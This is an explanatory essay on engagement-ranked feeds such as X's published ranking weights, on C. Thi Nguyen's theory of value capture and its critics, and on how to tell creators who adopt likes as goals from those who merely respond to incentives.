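# Whether people adopt platform metrics as their own goals under engagement-optimised recommendation

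## Recommenders, visible metrics and the people who use them

A recommender is a system that chooses which items a person sees and in what order, usually by predicting how that person will respond to each one. YouTube, TikTok, Instagram and X (formerly Twitter) all build their main feeds this way. Engagement means the responses a platform records, such as clicks, likes, replies, shares and time spent looking. These platforms also show counts of likes, views and followers next to posts and accounts, so anyone who posts gets a running score.

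Critics have long suspected that people come to adopt platform metrics as their own goals. For example, someone who started a channel to teach chemistry might gradually come to care about views and make whatever attracts them. But people may instead notice what the platform rewards and change what they do while still wanting what they wanted before, which would explain many of the same facts. Choosing between these explanations requires some knowledge of what a recommender computes and how much of it users can see.

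Answering this question also requires distinguishing creators (anyone who posts, paid or not) from viewers (anyone who consumes what the recommender serves). Most people who post play both roles. *How Do Content Producers Respond to Engagement on Social Media Platforms?* (Mummalaneni, Yoganarasimhan and Pathak, 2026) reports figures for 4.9 million Twitter users who posted during a study in 2021. Over two weeks, the median user wrote about six tweets, received three likes and gave twenty.

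### How a feed is ranked

The simplest form of engagement ranking gives each post one score per viewer. According to Mummalaneni and colleagues, Twitter's 2021 system estimated the probability that a viewer would engage with a post if they saw it, then showed posts in descending order of that probability. The estimate used the viewer's past engagement, the post's topic and popularity, and the earlier popularity of its author.

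Current systems split "engage" into many separate responses and give each one a weight:

$$\text{score}(v,i)=\sum_k w_k \cdot P(\text{response } k \mid v \text{ sees } i)$$

Here *v* is the viewer, *i* is the item, *k* indexes the possible responses, and *w* is the weight the platform has chosen for each response. Responses that are bad signs, such as muting the author or reporting the post, have negative weights.

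X is the best place to see this because it publishes its ranking code. The documentation for xAI's *X algorithm* (2026) describes a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, that predicts engagement probabilities for each post. The post's final score is a weighted combination of these probabilities. An unsigned walk-through of the August 2026 code, *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, counts about sixty predictions per post. Each request starts with a few thousand candidate posts, of which 50 remain after scoring and 35 reach the screen.

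Suppose three original posts compete for the top of one viewer's feed, all from accounts that the viewer follows and that do not follow back. The probabilities below are invented. The weights come from the August release, as copied from X's file in *X published the real rules of reach* (Foreground Digital, 2026). The example includes only five types of response.

| Predicted response | Weight | Sunset photo | Provocative political claim | Guide to filing taxes |
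|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Reply | 5 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Copy the link | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0.006 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.001 |
| Report | −234 | 0 | 0.0002 | 0 |
| **Score** | | **0.107** | **0.200** | **0.167** |

For the political claim, the sum is 0.02 + 0.40 − 0.173 − 0.047 = 0.200. It ranks first, almost entirely because of its 8% chance of a reply. The photo ranks last, even though it is five times as likely as the political claim to get a like.

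The weights multiply predicted probabilities for one viewer, not counts of what other people have already done. The claim that one report cancels 468 likes, which spread widely in August, is therefore a misreading. It came from dividing 234 by 0.5. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains that reports are so rare that their predicted probability is tiny, and it affects the order only if the weight is very large. The same reasoning partly accounts for the weight of 20 on copying a link, which few people do.

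The system then adjusts the summed score. Posts from accounts the viewer does not follow keep 75% of their score, so the tax guide would drop to 0.125 if the viewer did not follow its author. Each further post by the same author keeps a smaller share of its score, down to a minimum of 25%. The system can also lift one little-seen post by a small account to around the fifteenth or sixteenth slot to find out whether anyone likes it.

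X keeps changing the weights. By early December 2026, a like counted for 0.708 and "not interested" for −55.72, according to *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, X user Mick's reading of the newest release. With those two weights in the table and the rest unchanged from August, the same viewer would see the same posts in a different order. The tax guide moves to the top with 0.171, ahead of the political claim at 0.159 and the photo at 0.136. X had raised the penalty for "not interested" four times in about four months, so a creator who learned the August order by trial and error would have learned an order that was already out of date.

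This degree of openness is recent. Twitter first released ranking code in 2023. *How the X (Twitter) Algorithm Works in 2026* (Partridge, 2026) lists its weights as 0.5 for a like, 13.5 for a reply, 75 for a reply that the post's author then engaged with, and −369 for a report. That release was partial, and Social Media Today notes that the regular updates Elon Musk promised never followed. X published a rebuilt system in January 2026 and added the weights in August. Gregor Wiedemann, a computational social scientist quoted in the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, considered the 2026 code less transparent than it looks because a learned model selects the posts. The code shows that a predicted reply has a weight of 5, but not why the model expects a particular viewer to reply to a particular post.

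### Why platforms rank by engagement

The usual defence is that a platform would like to show people what benefits them but cannot observe benefit, so it uses engagement as a stand-in. Mummalaneni and colleagues give this as the standard rationale. The negative weights make the defence a little stronger than its critics tend to allow, since a viewer who taps "not interested" is judging the item directly, and the formula lowers the item's score in response. Pensler (2026) reported in *Auf GitHub* that when X released its code in August, its vice president of product, Keith Coleman, described the aim as a system that people like and trust and that feels fair.

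Platforms also have a financial motive to make feeds engaging, because people who stay on the site longer see more advertisements. *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, from CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, sets out this motive plainly. Companies stress different reasons to different audiences. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, offers advertisers engagement, but when Mark Zuckerberg announced in 2018 that Facebook's feed would favour posts from friends and family over those from businesses and media, the reason he gave was users' wellbeing.

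Ziv Epstein and colleagues tested how well engagement reflects people's values in a study of 715 X users, summarised in Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026). The users completed a survey based on a standard list of 19 basic human values. The researchers then scored the posts in each user's two feeds against the same list. The "Following" feed shows accounts the user chose, and an algorithm selects the posts in the "For You" feed. The algorithm was more likely to amplify posts that conflicted with a user's stated values than posts that matched them. The researchers' explanation is that people engage more with posts they disagree with, and the ranker counts an angry reply as a sign that the user wants more such posts.

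That is a serious problem for the measurement defence, at least on X. The finding is weaker evidence about whether anyone's values changed. The study measures the gap between people's feeds and their stated values, and that gap exists only because people still report values that their feeds do not match.

Nikita Bier of X blamed the reply predictor for the spread of ragebait (posts written to provoke angry responses), according to Bonk (2026) in *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats*. Bier also said that the company had shifted the predictor's weight towards friends' posts. The published code contains a change of that kind, under which a predicted reply to an original post counts for 20 instead of 5 when the author and viewer follow each other.

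### The hidden objective and the visible count

The ranking objective and visible metrics are different quantities, though ordinary talk about "the algorithm" and "the numbers" conflates them. The ranking objective is what engineers build the recommender to maximise. On X, it is the weighted sum above. Each value applies to one viewer and one post at one moment, and creators never see it. A visible metric is a count that the platform displays, such as likes or followers.

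A creator who tries to maximise likes is not maximising reach, though the two overlap enough that many people will never notice the difference. The sunset photo would get the most likes per showing but the fewest showings. X labels "like if you agree" posts as bait and, by Mick's reading, its current formula gives bookmarks no weight.

Exposure and likes overlap because each helps to produce the other. When Twitter multiplied the scores of randomly chosen users by 16 for two weeks in 2021, those users averaged 724 engagements against 269 for everyone else, although the median was 8 in both groups. Likes also increased exposure directly in Twitter's 2021 system, because popularity was one of the inputs to the prediction. The effect is less direct in the current code, where the weighted sum does not include a post's like count. Early likes still help to decide which new post from an account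 with under 50,000 followers is tried out on strangers, and Mick found that the first and 32nd likes each open another way for strangers to come across the post. Followers also help, since original posts reach them without the 25% discount.

A high count depends partly on how much people liked something and partly on how often the system showed it. Creators on Twitter in 2021 could not separate the two, because the platform showed them their engagements but not how many times their tweets had appeared in feeds. Someone who takes a jump in likes as proof of better work may be seeing a change in distribution.

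### Two feedback loops

In the creator loop, a creator posts, the recommender shows the post to some audience, and the creator sees the resulting counts before deciding what to make next. The ranking objective shapes the work even if the creator doesn't know what it is. If predicted replies carry a lot of weight, posts that draw replies reach more people and get higher counts, and the creator learns from those counts.

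Some creators on X no longer have to learn it that way. Coleman suggested that users feed the source code and their own account data to a language model and ask what is holding their posts back. Social Media Today thought this could be valuable to people in X's revenue-sharing programme. Mick's thread is a product of this, and rewrites the weight file as a list of things to post and avoid. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm*, an analysis of the 2023 code, had already warned that publication could help people game the ranking.

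The target that creators aim for changes partly in response to their efforts to reach it. In November 2026, X introduced labels for posts that push people to reply, share or click. According to X, such a post gets no credit for the predicted likelihood of the action it pushes. It is unclear whether this rule is in force, because the public code omits the last switch that controls it.

The feedback loop between a viewer and a recommender works without a visible score. A viewer scrolls, lingers on some things and replies to others, and the system records this and uses it to choose what to offer next. In X's code, the viewer's recent history affects both which posts are considered and how they rank, and there is also a longer-lasting profile of the viewer. A person who replies angrily to three posts about a politician will probably see more posts about that politician. The change isn't shown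 as a number on the screen, so the viewer can only try to work out from a somewhat different feed which of their actions caused it.

The creator and viewer loops differ, so evidence about one does not apply to the other. Researchers test the creator loop when they give people extra likes, and the viewer loop when they change the order of a feed. Changing the order can have large effects on what people watch even if no one cares about a metric.

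### What could be adopted, and by whom

A creator can literally adopt a metric as a goal, because they can see the number and want it to rise for its own sake. They can check it first thing in the morning, compare it with last month's and feel that a post failed because its number was low, whatever the post was for. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen uses the term "value capture" for cases where a simplified outside measure comes to dominate someone's reasoning in this way. The creator adopts the visible metric, not the ranking objective, which is a sum of predicted probabilities that differs for every viewer and is hardly something a person could want.

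The idea of adopting platform metrics as goals mostly doesn't apply to viewers. They don't scroll to raise their own predicted probability of replying, and the like counts they see belong to other people's posts. A viewer might come to treat those counts as a measure of what is worth reading, which would be a real but narrow case of adopting a metric. People who worry that recommenders change viewers' goals usually mean that viewers come to want more of whatever engages them. For example, viewers might want quarrels where they once wanted news of their friends. Researchers call this recommender-induced preference change. If it happens, it improves the platform's results on an objective that the viewer doesn't know about.

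For both creators and viewers, the question is whether behaviour moves towards the metric and whether goals move with it. Creators may make more of what scores well, and viewers may consume more of what engages them, without either group changing what it wants. For example, a novelist might post increasingly combative opinions because they reach more people. The novelist may still just want to sell novels, and would drop the opinions if they stopped helping. Or the novelist may now want the replies themselves, and would keep posting even if book sales suffered. As long as the opinions bring in both replies and readers, both motives lead to the same posts.

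## What it means to adopt a metric as one's own goal

Two novelists could post the same combative opinions, one to sell books and the other because getting replies has become a goal in itself. Nguyen (2024) gives the fullest account of this difference in *Value Capture*. In his opening example, a relative toured Europe with two friends who wore Fitbits, wristbands that count steps. The friends would not go to the opera because it offered too few steps, and they cancelled dinners when they were short of the day's target. Nguyen guesses that they never decided steps mattered more than art or friendship, but put steps first because they had a number attached.

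### Three conditions

Value capture, as Nguyen defines it, requires three things:

1. Someone has values that are rich, subtle or still taking shape.
2. That person's surroundings, often an institution, offer an explicit version of some value, usually a simplified or numerical one.
3. The explicit version, unmodified, comes to dominate how the person reasons about what to do in that part of life.

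"Someone" can be a group, such as a university department or a government. A metric "dominates" only if it becomes the main source of reasons for acting in the domain it measures. A YouTuber who checks her view count every morning but still makes the film she had planned has not adopted the metric as her own goal.

The word "unmodified" matters too, because people often adjust the values they take from family, friends and professions. A friend taught Nguyen to love jazz, and over the years he worked out for himself what thrilled him in it. A creator can do the same to a metric, for instance by deciding to count only views from people who finish the video and write in with a question. Because she has adjusted the metric, she may think about it all day without meeting the third condition.

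Nguyen's concept of value capture includes both replacement, in which a metric displaces values that someone already held, and shortcuts, in which someone who is still working out what to care about adopts a ready-made value. He also distinguishes wholesale capture, which changes how people describe their values, from application capture, which doesn't. An academic with application capture would still say that she cares about truth and understanding, but she would judge an article's success by its citations and start to write more articles like the highly cited ones.

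He suspects that application capture is as common as wholesale capture. If so, asking people what they value will miss many cases. The survey of X users whose stated values clashed with their feeds could not have detected application capture in users who also post, because they would give the same answers as before they were captured.

Application capture is also hard to tell from an honest mistake. A chemistry teacher might watch her view counts because she believes that popular videos teach more people. Suppose she then sees quiz results showing that viewers of the popular videos learned nothing. If she treated views only as evidence of learning, she will change what she makes. If she accepts the results but still feels that the popular videos were the good ones, the view count has become her standard of success. Someone can adopt a metric in this sense without wanting it for its own sake,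 because they keep their original final goal and use the metric to judge whether they have reached it.

Two everyday uses of metrics fall outside the definition. People use a controlled proxy when they aim at a simple number for the sake of something richer and occasionally check that it still serves that purpose. Nguyen imagines wanting to feel less clumsy after too much time at a laptop. He tries to increase his Fitbit step count for a few months, then asks whether his body works better and, depending on the answer, keeps the Fitbit, drops it or adds other goals. People can also treat a metric purely as information. Someone who wants to become an immigration activist may look up law-school rankings because a prestigious degree brings influence, and still choose a lower-ranked school that teaches activism better.

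A metric is a controlled proxy as long as people keep checking whether it serves their larger goal. Capture occurs when they stop checking, which can happen without anyone noticing. Nguyen has heard many people say that they started wearing a Fitbit for their health or happiness and found, years later, that they had forgotten about that goal.

### Hard cases

Suppose someone wears a step counter for two years and then, after a bad knee and some thought, throws it away. Her capture by the metric seems to have lasted while she walked on the bad knee without asking why, and to have ended when she asked. Her later reflection does not show that she was in charge all along. The two friends in Europe could also have thrown their counters away after the holiday, and the cancelled dinners would still not have been part of a well-managed fitness plan.

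A journalist whose pay depends on page views is harder to classify. Nguyen's examples of capture include newspapers that chase clicks over their own sense of what is newsworthy, and page views occupy this journalist's working day. But if she writes celebrity gossip to cover the rent and would go back to council meetings on a fixed salary, the rent dominates her reasoning. The definition therefore gives the wrong answer unless "dominate" refers to what ultimately governs her choices, rather than what occupies her thoughts. She might still be captured despite being paid for page views, for example if she came to feel, on her day off, that the gossip was her best work because it drew the most readers. Creators in X's revenue-sharing programme are in her position, so their behaviour alone reveals little about their goals.

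A fifteen-year-old who opens a TikTok account with no particular aim has nothing for the metric to replace, so a before-and-after comparison would show no loss. She meets the first condition only if she is still developing her values, which is a safe assumption at fifteen. If she adopts the metric as her goal, she does so without first forming one of her own. Other newcomers arrive already wanting to be popular. In *How Twitter Gamifies Communication* (2021), Nguyen argues that even their goal may change, since there are many ways to be popular and follower counts measure only one.

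Nguyen counts voluntary capture as capture, and thinks that many people who buy Fitbits or use Duolingo, a language app that awards points, want to be captured. They know that their willpower is weak and that the points will move them. But someone who would delete the app as soon as it stopped helping has a controlled proxy, however hard she chases points from day to day. She is captured only once she no longer supervises the arrangement as she did when she installed the app, even if she intended this from the start.

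### From law schools to feeds

Nguyen treats the existence of value capture as an empirical matter that other scholars have documented. His favourite study is *Engines of Anxiety*, by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, which examines the law-school rankings in the magazine *US News & World Report*. As he relates their findings, American law schools used to pursue different missions, such as academic research, corporate law or serving local communities. Applicants read about the missions, visited schools, talked to people and had to think about what they wanted from a legal career. Then the magazine began to rank the schools, based mostly on their entering students' grades and test scores and on how many of their graduates found jobs. Schools that stuck to a distinctive mission fell in the rankings and lost donations and student interest, and most schools gave in to the pressure.

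Administrators may have changed their behaviour without changing their goals. A dean who thinks the ranking is nonsense still has to keep the school open, and Nguyen grants that perverse incentives could explain what the deans did. He finds the applicants stronger evidence that people adopt a ranking as their own goal. Some applicants were also responding to incentives, since employers look at the rankings. But Espeland and Sauder studied online discussions among applicants and concluded that most seemed to care about rank directly. Those applicants assumed that they should aim for the "best" school, and that the best school was the one ranked highest.

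That inference is weaker than he allows. An applicant who wants a good job, and who knows that employers and other applicants all use the same list, has excellent reason to go to the highest-ranked school that will take her, and to call it "the best" in an online forum without explaining herself each time. It is hard to tell from her posts whether she wants the rank itself or only the job it can help her get. The informative applicants would be those whose career goals and the rankings favoured different schools, as happened with the would-be activist.

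Another of his examples, the United Nations' Human Development Index, avoids part of this problem. The index ranks countries by quality of life. Nguyen follows the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry, who reports that the committee behind it warned loudly about how much the ranking left out. Governments largely ignored the warnings and became intent on raising their rank, although no concrete reward depended on it. The example doesn't rule out incentives altogether, since a minister might still want a better rank to show voters.

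Creators are closer to the schools in the law-school story than to the applicants. The magazine scores schools as a platform scores posts, and it is the schools' conduct, not the applicants', that incentives can explain. Applicants consult the schools' scores much as viewers use like counts to decide what is worth reading. The comparison is inexact, because an applicant also shares in the prestige of the school that admits her. Still, the part of the case that best supports capture is about the applicants, who mostly read the scores.

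Feeds also differ from rankings in that applicants choose once, whereas creators get a new score with every post, so they have more chances to adopt the metric as a goal and to learn what scores well. A like is also more ambiguous than a rank, which people read as a verdict on quality. *Living With Everyday Evaluations* (2021), a study of artists on Instagram, finds that this ambiguity leads the artists to evaluate the evaluations, which is the sort of supervision a controlled proxy needs. Yet the study also argues that Instagram's design encourages an economic way of judging that crowds out others, and that this affects how the artists make art and even how they understand themselves.

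Money is a poor explanation for why most people post, since a typical user gets too few likes to make a living from them. Ordinary users who chase likes may still want other people's approval, but people had that goal before Twitter existed.

In January 2026 Nguyen published *The Score*, a book for general readers that extends the argument to many kinds of scoring system, from likes to school rankings. Around its release he described his own case to the journalist Chris Hayes, in an interview excerpted in Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy*. He had gone into philosophy for questions about the meaning of life, but graduate school introduced him to surveys that rank journals and departments. He became obsessed with moving up the rankings and found himself writing papers that bored him. Eventually he realised that he had passed up law and Silicon Valley for a profession that made sense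 only as a labour of love, and was doing work in it that he hated.

This is better evidence than the forum posts in one respect, because he describes his own motive and says that he acted on it against his own enjoyment. But philosophers' careers also depend on where they publish, so ordinary ambition could have produced the same boring papers. The definition he gave Hayes is also looser than the one in the 2024 paper. It says that a simplified version of someone's values "takes over", but doesn't require that version to be unmodified or make an exception for controlled proxies, so it is easy to apply to anyone who watches a number.

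### Does Twitter turn conversation into a game?

The 2021 chapter makes the case about social media. Nguyen concentrates on the visible scores and leaves algorithmic filtering to other critics. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People talk for many reasons, including to inform, to persuade, to make friends and to understand something together.
2. Twitter gives every post an immediate, public, numerical score, which anyone can compare with anyone else's.
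3. Scores make an activity more enjoyable, as they do in games, because they supply a clear goal in place of uncertain ones.
4. People get that enjoyment only if they adopt the score as their goal, at least for the moment.
5. Likes, retweets and follower counts leave out much of what people talk for.
6. So people who take up the enjoyment on offer exchange their reasons for talking for a narrower one.

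Nguyen reserves the word "gamification" for cases in which a user adopts the score as a goal, and calls the technology that invites this "design for gamification". He stresses that Twitter users can refuse. His argument describes what happens to those who adopt the score and leaves open how many do.

In a real game, replacing one's own goals with the game's does no harm. Nguyen borrows an account of games from the philosopher Bernard Suits, for whom playing means taking on unnecessary obstacles for the sake of the struggle. A marathon runner doesn't take a taxi to the finish line because she wants to get there by running. Nguyen adds that many players want to win only while the game lasts, as in charades. He and his spouse like games at which they are evenly matched, so neither reads a strategy guide that would give one of them an advantage. Conversation on Twitter has no such boundary. People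 take one another's posts as sincere, and the goals that a player puts aside there, such as finding out what is true, were worth having.

Defenders of the scores can dispute premise 5. If each person likes posts according to their own values, then a like count adds all those values together and might measure success quite well. Nguyen replies that the button records a first reaction, which favours posts that people already agree with over ideas that take weeks to absorb. It also records only yes or no. He borrows a comparison from Matt Strohl, a critic of Rotten Tomatoes, the site that scores films by their percentage of favourable reviews. A film that every critic finds slightly above average gets 100%, while one that half find brilliant and half find baffling gets 50%. Similarly, a teacher may be content to say something in class that reaches only one or two students, but a count of likes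 would make it look like a failure. Even if likes reflected everyone's values perfectly, a community of writers chasing them would all be trying to please the same crowd.

Users could instead treat likes as a rough short-term guide, the way runners treat mileage as a guide to fitness. Likes would then be a controlled proxy, but Nguyen answers that Twitter makes the control difficult because the score appears everywhere and users cannot change how it works. The second reason is weak, since runners can't change the length of a mile either. They can still stop caring about miles when their knees hurt, and a Twitter user is equally free to ignore likes from strangers or to judge a post by who replied.

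Premise 4 is the most doubtful. A musician can enjoy applause without playing for it, because it shows that people enjoyed the music, which is what she already wanted. Likes may please people in the same way. If so, users can enjoy them without changing their goals, and pleasure at a rising count is not evidence that someone has adopted it as a goal.

Nguyen describes users who escape capture. A value-independent user, such as an activist who needs followers to be heard, watches the numbers closely but will not post something popular that would hurt the cause. A game-playing user chases likes for an evening's fun, then forgets them. The posts may mislead anyone who takes them seriously, but the player's lasting values don't change. This complicates the evidence, because someone who sincerely wants likes for an hour may only be playing.

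Other philosophers dispute the argument or explain differently why people want likes. In *Why Twitter does not gamify communication*, a reply in *Inquiry*, Browning and Adams (2023) reject its conclusion. *Please Like This Paper* (McDonald, 2021) agrees that public tallies corrupt motives, because they lead people to put high engagement ahead of meaningful engagement, but describes the tallies as a form of social capital. On that account, people have an ordinary reason to want likes, just as they have a reason to want money or connections, and can pursue them without changing their final goals.

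Marsili (2025), in *How online misinformation works*, objects to the lack of direct evidence for the gamification account and calls it "primarily conjectural". The criticism is fair, because the gamification chapter reasons from the nature of games and the design of the interface. It cites research which found that tweets loaded with moral emotion are more likely to go viral, but that research concerns which tweets spread, and people who post outrage may have many different goals.

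### Why captured values might fit badly

Whether people adopt a metric as their own goal is a separate question from whether they suffer for it, though Nguyen once defined value capture to include both. *Automated Influence and Value Collapse* (White, 2024) quotes the version from Nguyen's 2020 book on games, in which the last step is "Our lives get worse." Under that definition, a person whose life went well could not be a case of capture. Nguyen's 2024 paper drops the last step and allows for a capitalist who cares only about money, feels no inner conflict and is full of energy, so how happy someone is doesn't settle whether they have been captured.

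Nguyen argues that adopting a public metric exactly as it stands is harmful because people give up the process of adjustment through which their values come to suit them. He draws on the philosopher Elijah Millgram, who holds that people learn what to value by taking up a goal, finding life under it absorbing or dull, and adjusting. Nguyen began rock climbing with the usual aim of moving up the scale of difficulty, but that aim made him miserable. He then started looking for elegant climbs and trying to do them delicately, and came home from trips happy.

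Institutions have good reason to keep their metrics rigid. Nguyen borrows an example from the historian Theodore Porter. The English once measured land in hides, and a hide was enough land to support an average family. A hide was smaller where the land was fertile, so only people who knew the area could say how big one was. A distant government finds acres much easier to handle. Likes resemble acres because Twitter has to count them by the same rule for every user, or no one could compare the totals. In Nguyen's view, the uniformity that makes a metric useful across a large institution also makes it a poor fit for particular people, so a better-designed metric would not solve the problem.

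This shows a tendency at most. Some climbers flourish when they pursue the difficulty scale, as he acknowledges, and some creators presumably flourish when they pursue view counts. Capture also need not stop people from learning, since he did notice that his own papers bored him.

Large groups can end up with values that fit badly even when they choose their own targets. Nguyen calls this value swamping. In his lightly fictionalised example, the humanities departments at his university organise against budget cuts and agree to seek 5% more faculty positions and a 20% increase in the representation of people of colour. He would have liked creativity on the list, but no one could track it from year to year. Likes are a mixed case because users supply them, but adopting them as a goal belongs under value capture because the company decided what to count.

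People often consent to value capture, but Nguyen argues that their consent doesn't show that the value suits them. He compares it to accepting a software licence, where the only choice is the whole package or nothing. Critics may add that all values have social origins. Nguyen agrees, but he distinguishes capture by what people do with a value after they adopt it. Someone who gets a love of jazz from a friend can go on to reshape it, whereas in capture the person leaves the value unchanged.

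The objection from weakness of will is harder to answer. Jane McGonigal, an influential advocate of gamification, argues that points can make dull but worthwhile tasks enjoyable. A person who would otherwise never learn any Spanish is not obviously worse off for chasing points in it. Nguyen accepts that scores motivate people but insists that they also do harm, and that the harm depends on the activity. Learning a language may have a simple enough target for a score to do little damage, but conversation does not. Scores can also motivate people against their own wishes, which is hardly a cure for weakness of will. When Disney introduced leaderboards for speed among its hospitality workers, productivity and injuries both rose. The workers called the system the "electronic whip" and said that they detested it but couldn't help responding to it.

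In the argument from fit, control over one's values matters only because it leads to better-fitting values. An earlier draft of Nguyen's argued instead that capture is wrong because it deprives people of control over their own values. He reports in a note that he gave up this argument in response to work on relational autonomy, especially by feminist critics of idealised pictures of the autonomous person. It needs a standard of autonomy strict enough to condemn taking one's target from a Fitbit but loose enough to permit taking one's religion from a grandmother. He remains undecided about whether a more refined version could succeed, but the argument from fit doesn't depend on one.

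### Value collapse

Nguyen's theory of value collapse explains why people might not notice and change course when captured values make them bored or miserable. White uses it to replace what he calls the control argument, the popular claim that apps control what people do by seizing their attention automatically. Targeted advertising should be the best demonstration of such control, but it mostly fails. People clicked on 44% of banner ads in 1994 and click on fewer than 1% today. In one 2009 study, about 8% of users accounted for 85% of the clicks. Psychologists have also moved away from a sharp division between attention that people direct and attention that a stimulus grabs, because past rewards and motivation guide attention in ways that fit neither description.

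White instead proposes a loop that begins with people attending to what they value. An explicit value, such as a follower count, clearly defines what is relevant. Experiences that might show someone that the value is too narrow mostly fall outside that definition, so the person has no motive to look at them. For example, a creator who values her follower count could find out whether her most-watched videos taught anyone anything, but she has no reason to check.

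White cites a 2011 experiment by Brian Anderson and colleagues as evidence that values steer attention. Participants learned, without realising it, to associate a colour with winning money. In later tasks the colour was irrelevant, but it slowed their search for a new target, and slowed it more when it appeared close to the target. Past reward can evidently draw attention away from what a person is trying to do. White admits that the study somewhat conflates value with reward and that a laboratory search is little like a feed. The delays were also momentary, whereas value collapse would have to last for months or years. Nguyen's accounts of climbing and academic philosophy also both describe someone who was subject to a metric and noticed that it was making him miserable.

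White applies the theory to viewers as well as to people who post. Platforms describe users by thin measures such as clicks and views, and users come to value thin measures too. White treats these as ultimately the same thing, but a platform can describe a viewer crudely without the viewer adopting the description. He also counts it as capture when advertising ties a value such as being "cool" to a pair of Nikes, even if nobody clicks. Someone who buys the shoes for that reason may end up with a poorer idea of coolness, but they have not adopted a metric as a goal.

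## How to tell a changed goal from an adaptation

Suppose a chemistry teacher's YouTube channel began with careful lessons and, three years later, shows mostly explosions. Her videos have moved towards whatever gets likes. At least seven explanations could account for such a shift, and only the first says that she has adopted likes as a goal:

1. She has a new final goal. She wants likes for their own sake, not just for what they bring.
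2. She is responding to money or reach. Popular videos earn advertising income and sell her textbook.
3. She is behaving strategically towards the recommender. She posts explosions so that it will show her next lesson to more people.
4. She has formed a habit. Explosions once paid off, and she now films one every Friday without considering anything else.
5. She has learned something, or thinks she has. She takes likes as evidence that explosions make better videos.
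6. She has weak self-control. Each week she plans a lesson, then thinks of the numbers and gives in.
7. Chemistry channels in general have shifted through selection. Teachers who disliked chasing likes stopped posting, and those who remain always wanted them.

Several of these can be true of one person at once.

### Why one choice cannot settle it

A small model shows what an observer can and can't learn from her choices. A creator picks between two pieces. By her own standards, piece A has a craft value of 8, and it will get 100 likes. Piece B has a craft value of 5 and will get 400 likes. Her utility, a number for how much she wants each piece, is

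$$U = \text{craft} + (w + r) \times \frac{\text{likes}}{100}$$

Here *w* is the weight a creator puts on likes for their own sake, and *r* is the weight she puts on what likes bring. A creator with application capture also behaves as if *w* were high, regardless of what she says about craft.

If *w* + *r* = 1.2, A is worth 8 + 1.2 = 9.2 and B is worth 5 + 4.8 = 9.8, so she picks B. She does so whether the 1.2 is all *w* or all *r*. B has 3 fewer points of craft than A but 300 more likes, so she picks it whenever *w* + *r* is greater than 1. We can infer from her choice that the sum is above 1, but not how much of it is *w* and how much is *r*.

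Now suppose that likes stop bringing her anything, so that *r* falls to zero. A captured creator, whose 1.2 was all *w*, still picks B. One whose 1.2 was all *r* switches to A, by 8 to 5. A creator who makes B out of habit also stays with B, so a second change is needed to distinguish her from the captured creator. If the payoff stays at zero but the likes are swapped, so that A gets 400 and B gets 100, the captured creator switches to A, which is now worth 12.8 to her against 6.2 for B, while the habitual creator keeps making B.

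| Creator | Likes pay, B gets more | Likes pay nothing, B gets more | Likes pay nothing, A gets more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captured (*w* = 1.2, *r* = 0) | B | B | A |
| Instrumental (*w* = 0, *r* = 1.2) | B | A | A |
| Habitual | B | B | B |

An experimenter could get the same information from one choice by adding a third piece. Suppose C has a craft value of only 4 but gets 500 likes, A and B get 100 likes each, and likes pay nothing. The captured creator picks C, which they value at 10.0, compared with 9.2 for A and 6.2 for B. The instrumental creator picks A, and the habitual creator picks B.

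Real creators probably have mixed motives. Someone with *w* = 0.6 and *r* = 0.6 also starts with B, but switches to A when the payoff ends, because A then scores 8.6 and B 7.4. She looks purely instrumental even though she cares a fair amount about likes. That may not matter for value capture as Nguyen defines it, which requires the metric to dominate her reasoning. To measure a smaller weight like hers, an experimenter can offer a choice in which gaining popularity means giving up less craft. For 300 extra likes, a creator will give up one point of craft if *w* is above 1/3, and two points if it is above 2/3. A creator who gives up one point but not two therefore has a *w* between 1/3 and 2/3.

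A precise estimate of a creator's *w* doesn't show that it changed, because she may have had the same weight when she joined. Researchers have to measure the same people twice to detect a change. Otherwise, some people leaving can look like others changing their goals. Suppose 100 creators each make the kind of content they prefer, half A and half B. If 30 of those making A quit, the share making B rises from 50% to 71%, even though nobody's preference has changed.

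Learning from likes causes a different problem. Suppose a creator doesn't want likes but raises her estimate of a piece's craft value by 1.2 points for every 100 likes. She too will rate B at 9.8 and A at 9.2. When likes are no longer rewarded, she will still pick B because she thinks it's the better piece, so removing the reward can't distinguish her from a captured creator.

### Stable tastes under new conditions

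Some economists would deny that *w* ever needs to change. In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, Stigler and Becker (1977) proposed treating tastes as stable over time and similar between people, and using prices and incomes to explain any change in behaviour. They compared tastes to the Rocky Mountains, which people don't argue about because the mountains will still be there next year and are the same for everyone.

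Stigler and Becker defend this claim by distinguishing the goods people buy from the things they ultimately want. In their model, households combine goods, time and skill to produce "commodities" such as the appreciation of music. Each commodity has a shadow price, which is the value of the goods and time needed to produce a little more of it. People who hear a lot of good music often come to listen to more. Stigler and Becker argue that this happens because listening builds skill, so that an hour of music yields more appreciation than it used to, and not because their taste for music has grown. The shadow price of appreciation falls, and people with the same tastes as before consume more of it.

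Heroin has the opposite effect. Each use reduces the person's future capacity for euphoria, so the same euphoria later takes more of the drug. If the person still seeks almost as much euphoria when it takes more heroin to reach, heroin use rises while euphoria falls.

Creators may pursue more likes without valuing them more than before. A chemistry teacher's first explosion video took a week to film and her fiftieth takes an afternoon, so she can now earn likes in less time. Another creator may need more and more likes to feel equally pleased.

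Fashion is perhaps a closer comparison, because it involves competition for public standing. Stigler and Becker treat fashionable goods as a means to social distinction, *R* = *D* + *h*, where *D* comes from a person's social surroundings and *h* from her own efforts. Distinction is scarce, so when other people gain some, her *D* falls and she has to raise *h* to stay level. If follower counts confer distinction, a whole community of creators could work harder for followers every year without any of them caring more about distinction.

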